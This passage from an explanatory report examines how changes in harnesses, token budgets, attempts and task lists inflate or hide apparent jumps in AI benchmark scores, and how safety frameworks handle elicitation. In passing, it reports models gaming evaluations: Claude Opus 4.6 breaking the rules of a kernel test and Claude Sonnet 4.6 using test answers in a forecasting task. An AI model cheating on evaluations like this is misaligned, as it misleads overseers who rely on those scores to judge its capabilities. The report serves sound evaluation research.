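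Comparing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6 avoids this uncertainty because both scores are average bests. The speed-up rose almost ninefold, from 1.9 to 16.5 times. Both cards describe the task in the same words and use the same expert solution as a reference, so the task probably didn't change. However, neither card gives a time limit or names the harness for this task, and Anthropic adjusts its prompts after studying failed runs. Some of the rise could therefore come from better prompts or more time.

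Prompts tuned for an older model can also hide progress. On a separate set of AI research tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440, Sonnet 4 scored 0.365 and Opus 4 scored 0.355. Anthropic was still investigating the drop, but suggested that it might be partly due to prompts and settings optimised mainly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### 190 or 427 times on the kernel task

The Opus 4.6 card compares the model's results in two harnesses on a test of speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out a core calculation. The best speed-up was 190 times in Anthropic's standard harness and 427 times in an experimental one.

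Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one. By that estimate, changing the harness raised the same model's result from the equivalent of just under a working day of expert effort to more than a working week.

Opus 4's best run had reached about 73 times. The rise from 73 to 427 is 5.9-fold. Since speed-ups multiply, it splits into

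- a model part, 190 / 73 ≈ 2.6
- a harness part, 427 / 190 ≈ 2.2.

On this measure, the change of harness contributed almost as much as the change of model. This split assumes that Opus 4 ran in the same standard harness, which the Claude 4 card doesn't confirm. It also counts the change of model first and the change of harness second. The reverse order could give a different split, but calculating it would require a score for Opus 4 in the experimental harness, and none is available.

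Sonnet 4.6 reached 222.5 times in the standard harness, more than Opus 4.6 did. Comparing that figure with Opus's 427 times, which came from a different harness, would make Opus look far ahead.

Each of these scores comes from a model's best run, so one lucky or invalid run can determine it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 consistently broke the rules in two parts of a kernel test, but did not state whether this affected the 427 result. In a forecasting task, Sonnet 4.6 appeared to pass the threshold in two trials until reviewers found that it had used the test answers.

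### What Anthropic did with the scores

Anthropic cited the kernel result when it explained why its case for ruling out AI R&D-4 was weaker for Opus 4.6 than for any earlier model. A model reaches that threshold when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic thought the 427-fold speed-up showed that its tools had kept the model from using all of its ability.

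Most of the automated tests had become too easy to show that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five initially answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months, given better tools. Anthropic questioned all five and found they had meant a different threshold or had become more pessimistic. It then counted none of the 16 as believing the model could do the job.

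The survey isn't directly comparable with the one for Opus 4 either. Anthropic asked only four researchers about that model, and it asked whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work, without allowing for three months of improvements to tools.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but in a "gray zone". As a precaution, Anthropic prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy requires for models above the threshold. An error in the exact score would therefore have mattered less than under a rule based on a single number.

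Cybench had even less influence on a formal decision. When Anthropic released these models, its policy set no cyber threshold, and the company wrote in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that its assessment of the threat did not depend on Cybench.

### Figures that changed after the launch of GPT-6 Astra

Published scores can also change, as they did on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of the page from September 3. OpenAI posted the page shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and republished it with different results on five benchmarks. Some of the figures changed again afterwards. The last column below shows the scores on OpenAI's page as of September 5.

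| Model and benchmark | First version | Later version | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
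| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Forlini and TNW both gave 83% as Fable 5.1's latest FrontierMath score, but OpenAI had restored 87.8% by September 5. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and Fable 5.1's scores correspond to 36 solved in the first version and 32 in the later one.

The cyber score affects the apparent progress most. OpenAI built this version of ExploitBench from 20 serious weaknesses found in Chrome's JavaScript engine over the previous three months, because models might have seen older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0%, which is 7.1 times Sol's score of 5.5% but only 3.4 times 11.5%. On the original ExploitBench, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%.

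OpenAI gave two explanations for Sol's scores. It told Forlini that it might go back to reporting 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy for Sol. By September 5, it had restored the 5.5%, but in a footnote it called that score an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. It wrote that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when the model ran into fewer limits, and that customers using the model's maximum setting would not face the 300-turn limit.

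Both explanations could be true if the higher reasoning level let Sol do more in each turn, but they imply different baselines. The 5.5% score is a better measure of what customers could do with Sol under the benchmark's rules. The 11.5% score is more relevant to how close Sol had come to a dangerous ability, because OpenAI itself had access to the stronger setting and a serious attacker would not stop after 300 turns.

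The page doesn't state whether Astra also reached the turn limit or how many attempts were made per weakness. The score must average several attempts or include partial credit, because 5.5% of 20 is 1.1, not a whole number.

OpenAI gave more detail for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol. Astra led by 32.1 points with one attempt and 30.5 with four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would have raised the lead to 43.3 points.

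OpenAI removed ExploitGym's usual six-hour limit for Astra and Sol, though it said this had little effect because both models were fast. It listed Claude scores in the same table without saying whether the limit applied to those models.

These uncertainties did not determine whether Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber ability. Experts had also found that Astra could use previously unknown weaknesses to break into well-protected browsers and operating systems. That finding is stronger evidence than the exact size of Astra's lead over Sol.

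OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the page to give its best estimate of how available models perform. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said a company could quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better marketing figures. They also criticised the Astra system card for giving hardly any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI considered late changes normal, because the model version, compute, harness and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch.

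The changes give only limited support to the charge of deliberate inflation. Halving Astra's hallucination rate and lowering its rivals' mathematics scores made Astra look better, but OpenAI reversed both changes within two days. The lasting changes raised Astra's coding score by 0.2 points and the Claude models' health scores by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Raising Sol's cyber score had also made Astra's improvement look smaller.

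Chen wanted companies to report what had changed in a test whenever they revised a score. Anthropic did something close to this in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. In a dated list of corrections, the company explained that it had replaced a chart of ARC-AGI-1 scores because it had used the public test set instead of the semi-private one. OpenAI's page had a footnote about Sol's cyber score but no such list, so readers needed archived copies to find the other changes.

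## What the cases have in common, and how to read a claimed jump toward a dangerous threshold

The table compares each headline change with the change under the same test conditions. "Same model" means that only the conditions changed. "Half" means that testers ran the new model under the old conditions but did not run the old model under the new ones.

| Case | Headline change | Like-for-like change | Condition that changed | Missing comparison run? |
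|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SWE-bench to Verified | 16% to 33.2% | None, same model | Task list | Yes |
| Claude 2 to Devin, SWE-bench | 1.96% to 13.86% | Unknown | Harness | No |
| GPT-5 over Claude Opus 4.1, Verified | +0.4 points | About a tie (estimate) | 23 omitted tasks | No |
| GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% to 28.3% | None, if the release was the same | Harness | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Verified | 72.7% to 80.2% | None, same model | Attempts | Yes |
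| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench | 58.0% to 79.8% | None, same model | Harness | Yes |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% to 80.3% | Unknown | Limits, reasoning effort, harness | In part |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.1, SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% to 99.1% | Unknown | Repaired tasks, grading | No |
| Gemini Ultra over GPT-4, MMLU | +3.6 points | −0.2 with one answer, +2.7 with Google's rule | Samples per question | Yes |
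| Grok 3 over o3-mini-high, AIME 2025 | Ahead | −9.3 points with one answer | Majority vote | No |
| GPT-4o to o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 5% to 87.5% | Unknown | Samples, training on similar puzzles | No |
| o3 to GPT-5, FrontierMath | 25% to 26.3% | About +10.5 points, from the released o3 | Compute, perhaps harness | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% to 99.9% | +54.9 points | Harness | Half |
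| Claude Opus 5 with AVO, ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% to 100% | None, same model | Harness, set of games | No |
| Six models, Humanity's Last Exam | 24% to almost 50% | None, same models | Submissions, feedback | Yes |
| Leading models, AISI's cyber horizon | 2 to 14 hours | None, same models | Token budget | Yes |
| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 1.7 to 16 steps | +8.1 steps | Token budget | Half |
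| METR's doubling time since 2023 | 165 to 131 days | Mostly the same models | Task suite | In part |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's horizon | 11.3 to over 270 hours | None, same runs | Rule on cheating | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, Cybench | 79% to 100% | +11 points | Task list, perhaps thinking mode | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, Cybench | 44% to 60% | +40.6 points | Attempts, task list | Yes |
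| Claude Opus 4 to 4.6, kernel task | 73 to 427 times | 2.6-fold | Harness | Half |
| Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, training code | 3 to 52 times | Unknown | Perhaps average or best run | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench | 7.1-fold | Unclear, 3.4-fold from Sol's higher score | Reasoning level, turn limit | Unclear |

Leads over rival models were the most sensitive to test conditions. Gemini Ultra's lead disappeared when it and its rival each gave one answer per question, and GPT-5's lead shrank to about a tie after adjusting for the omitted tasks. Models released within months of each other often score only a few points apart, so a small change in conditions can reverse their order.

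Gains across a whole generation or more shrank less. GPT-6 Astra kept 55 points of its 92-point gain on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 8 of its 14 extra steps in The Last Ones. Both gains shrank by about 40% but were still very large.

In two rows, the headline comparison understated progress because the older model had been tested more generously. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had several attempts at each Cybench task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one. OpenAI's first FrontierMath score for o3 came from such compute-heavy settings that GPT-5 seemed hardly better eight months later. Keeping test conditions fixed can also understate progress. AISI gave every model the same 2.5 million tokens in its cyber tests, but the trend it measured was about 60% steeper when models had 50 million.

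Sometimes the older and newer models have been compared only under the old test conditions. If newer models gain more from better conditions, as they did in AISI's cyber tests, this comparison gives a lower estimate of how much better models contributed to the jump than a comparison under the new conditions would. It can also give a higher estimate, because older models sometimes gain more, as the older Claude model did from more elaborate harnesses on SWE-bench Verified.

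All of these cases attracted attention because the test conditions had changed or were in doubt, so they can't show how common the problem is among benchmark results in general.

### Speed of progress and level of danger

To measure how fast models are improving, a tester has to keep test conditions fixed. Otherwise the trend also reflects better harnesses, larger budgets and changes in the task list.

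To judge whether a model can already do something dangerous, a tester needs to test it under the strongest conditions a capable user could arrange. An attacker gets the same result whether an ability comes from the model or from the software around it. A gain from a better harness or a larger token budget therefore counts fully toward a capability threshold.

Other favourable conditions count only if an attacker would have them. Extra attempts count when the attacker can recognise success and keep trying after a failure, but a failed attack on a real network may alert the defenders. Feedback from a benchmark's hidden answers doesn't count, because a real attack has no answer key. Dropping tasks that the model failed, or letting it look up a published solution, raises the score without making the model more dangerous.

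Refusals can hide an ability completely. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested several models three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, with 11 successes and 106 refusals. It therefore succeeded in every attempt it didn't refuse, although those challenges may have been unusually easy. The low scores are evidence about the safeguards on the public versions, but almost none about what someone could do after getting round them.

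Some thresholds are defined partly by a rate of progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly defines its Critical level of self-improvement as either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

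A change in test conditions could make the rate-based versions of the threshold appear to have been crossed when they hadn't been. In its study of Anthropic, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, just short of double. Changed conditions that inflated the recent growth by a little over 5% would have raised that estimate to 2, although it was too uncertain anyway to show whether the speed-up had reached double.

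### An eight-hour threshold at two token budgets

Suppose a policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model has an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours. The threshold is invented, but AISI has published suitable horizons for the leading models: about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget between those two points, it is roughly

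2 hours × (budget / 2.5 million)^0.65.

| Token budget | 80% horizon | Past eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | No |
| 10 million | 4.9 hours (interpolated) | No |
| 21 million | 8 hours (interpolated) | Just |
| 50 million | 14 hours | Yes |

For the purpose of the policy, the models have already crossed the threshold, because almost any attacker could afford to run them with a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 each on average. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would instead conclude that the models were still two doublings short. At AISI's published rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, that would leave more than nine months to prepare.

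The models did not improve between the two tests, so the rise from 2 hours to 14 is not part of a trend in model ability. Fourteen hours is longer than AISI's longest task, but the eight-hour threshold is within the range AISI tested.

It is harder to say what a capable user could arrange when tasks are longer. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. A threshold for week-long tasks therefore needs to specify how much the attacker can spend on tokens. With the same model, a government agency may cross the threshold when a criminal with a few hundred dollars would not.

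### How to check a claimed jump

The following steps separate what a new score shows from what it only suggests.

1. Identify the exact model version. One name can cover several, as with the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview and the preview and release of o3.

2. List the conditions of both the new score and the earlier one. The list should cover the harness, the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, the reasoning effort, the attempts and submissions, any feedback, the tasks and the marking rule. Anything a source leaves out is unknown and may have changed.

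3. Look for a condition under which someone tested both models. It is often in a footnote, an appendix or an independent leaderboard. Developers also rerun older models in later reports, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench.

4. Calculate the like-for-like change, under both the old and the new conditions if the scores exist.

5. Compare the change with rerun noise. For one run of each model on the same n equally weighted tasks, chance gives the difference a standard deviation of at most √(0.5/n), if the tasks are independent. That is 3.2 percentage points for 500 tasks, 7.1 for 100 and 10 for 50. A difference of more than twice this size is unlikely to be noise.

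6. Put limits on what is missing. Count omitted tasks first as failures and then as successes, and estimate a missing score from the gain of another model that has scores under both sets of conditions.

7. Decide whether the result is evidence about speed, level or neither. A like-for-like change is evidence about speed. The highest valid score under conditions that a user could arrange is evidence about level. NVIDIA's perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, is evidence about level only.

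The right conclusion from these steps is often "unknown". Looser limits and higher reasoning effort explain part of the rise on SWE-bench Pro, but the rest reflects both a better model and a different harness, and possibly copied solutions. Attributing all of the rest to a better model would again count changed test conditions as model progress.

### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat a change in test conditions as faster progress in the models. Someone who attributed the 92-point rise on ARC-AGI-3 to a single model generation would expect far too much from the next one. Such forecasts can lead governments to prepare for the wrong date. When the predicted growth doesn't arrive, people may take later warnings less seriously.

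The opposite mistake is to dismiss a dangerous ability because only the harness changed. Claude Opus 4.6's extra speed-up on the kernel task in an experimental harness is not evidence of faster model progress, but Anthropic had good reason to treat it as a warning.

A better harness can also improve the performance of models that are already public. A developer can restrict access to a new model but can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. If a new harness takes an old model past a threshold, the safety assessment from that model's release is out of date.

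Testers therefore have two reasons to run old models under new conditions. The results supply what is missing from the comparison between generations, and they show whether a released model has become more dangerous. Developers rarely publish such results, perhaps because the tests cost money and make the new model look less impressive.

For decisions about safeguards, dismissing a real ability is usually the worse mistake, because unnecessary safeguards waste money and time, while missing ones could contribute to a serious attack. A developer also doesn't need to work out how much of a score came from the model and how much from the test conditions before acting on it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI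 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber research workloads remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

### What safety frameworks require about elicitation

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI developers with published policies for handling severe risks. Three of the leading developers differ considerably in what they promise about elicitation.

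OpenAI has the most specific rules. Its tests are meant to approximate everything the adversary in question could get out of the model, so it commits to using the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best harnesses available. It treats the result as a lower bound because harnesses keep improving after the test.

The framework can also require a new assessment when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, or when an agent substantially advances the frontier, even if OpenAI uses that agent only internally. One of the two definitions of the Critical cyber threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", so OpenAI could not consistently exclude an ability just because it came from the tools.

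These rules are from April 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that Astra might have reached the critical cyber threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less definite. The company will "seek to apply appropriate" harnesses and computing power, so that its tests cover the systems people are likely to build with the model. It acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its testers do, and that its tests should therefore be conservative. For AI research, though, it doesn't expect any other group to try significantly harder than it does.

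Google DeepMind also needs to know how fast models are improving. It sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level so that it is warned before a model could reach that level between two full assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds. It could do so unnecessarily if changed test conditions inflated the trend. Testing with a small fixed budget could instead hide progress and leave the safety margin too thin.

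Anthropic gives no specific rule on harnesses or token budgets in the main sections of its July 2026 policy. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish evaluation results in risk reports every three to six months. It says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This leaves Anthropic room to adopt better tests, but outsiders have to rely on each report to learn how much effort it put into the investigation.

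The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) and has a safety chapter for the models that pose the greatest risks. Under the code, risk assessment should take account of the software that people may foreseeably build around a model and the computing power available when it runs. An appendix to the code has a more detailed rule, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. Companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, for example by adjusting its computing power, harness and tools.

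The code is not legally binding, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Companies that don't sign it can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

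These elicitation rules all concern the level of danger, and none specifies a token budget. Two developers could claim to follow the same rule, use very different budgets, and reach opposite verdicts, as in the eight-hour example. A fixed budget would soon be outdated, because tokens get cheaper and tasks get longer. A more durable rule would require testers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what the attacker could pay, and to publish the budget at which they stopped.

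### Proposals for better reporting

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a "harness card". It would list the limits on a run, the tools, what history the model is given, the rules for retrying and stopping, the records kept, the model's permissions and the checks on its output. Filling it in takes little work, because the testers already have the information.

A card shows readers that the conditions changed, but not how much the change affected scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring that effect by testing at least two models in at least two harnesses. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses, twice each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the most basic harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, depending on the model. Changing the model within one harness changed scores by at most 5.0 points,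 and each model scored highest in one of the harnesses.

These results call for some caution. The basic harness lacked features such as retries after a failed command, so the experiment shows what such features add to a bare loop. Liu and Han compared three mature harnesses and found no clear winner. The two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point, though much larger differences would be normal on 100 tasks. Reruns by Bjarnason and colleagues typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which would be about 3.4 points on 100.

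The experiment cost $216 for 1,800 attempts. Testing the newest models on long tasks can cost far more. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $360,000 in total, so it would be unrealistic to require every developer to fill a complete grid for such benchmarks.

Gorinova and colleagues propose a less demanding requirement. Each leaderboard entry would list the versions of the model, harness, software environment and task list, and include at least one extra test that changes something other than the model from a fixed baseline. If the baseline were the harness used for earlier models, this test would supply the like-for-like score that is often missing. It would be the most useful single addition for readers who want to know how fast models are improving, though it would not show how much the new harness helps an old model.

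AISI recommends plotting score against budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the last score is only a lower bound. One set of runs with a large budget is enough to plot the whole curve. Kassianik and colleagues calculated two points this way on Cybench for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which solved 86.4% of the challenges for up to $2.10 each and 76.1% for up to $0.80. The estimate for the smaller budget may be too low, because the model wasn't told about the limit and so couldn't adjust its spending to it.

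A larger computing budget sometimes hardly helps. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the same model's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 on a set of defensive investigations, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. An average curve can also hide declines on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

ARC Prize's practice of labelling results from two harnesses is useful because the shared harness allows comparison between models, and the developer's harness comes closer to what customers can do. But the labels can be left out, as they were in coverage of Astra's launch and in ARC Prize's own results table.

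Reporting a rerun alongside each claimed difference would show that some gaps may be noise, as it did in Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses. Rerunning everything takes twice as much computation, but testers who already give each task several attempts can estimate the noise from those. Reruns matter most for small leads and small benchmarks, and would add little to a comparison between 8% and 63%.

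Some critics object to separating the model from the harness because customers always use them together. Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes products, but argue that a ranking of models has to isolate the model's contribution. They also admit that disclosure alone may not stop a developer from choosing the harness that makes its model look best, and that forcing everyone to use one harness would slow improvements to harnesses.

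Full disclosure has another drawback in tests of dangerous abilities, because a detailed description of the best attack harness could help attackers. OpenAI allows itself to redact published results for safety or to protect intellectual property. A developer could instead publish the limits, number of attempts, number of tasks and like-for-like score, and give the harness only to outside testers such as AISI. Readers could then check the size of a claimed jump without learning how to reproduce the attack.
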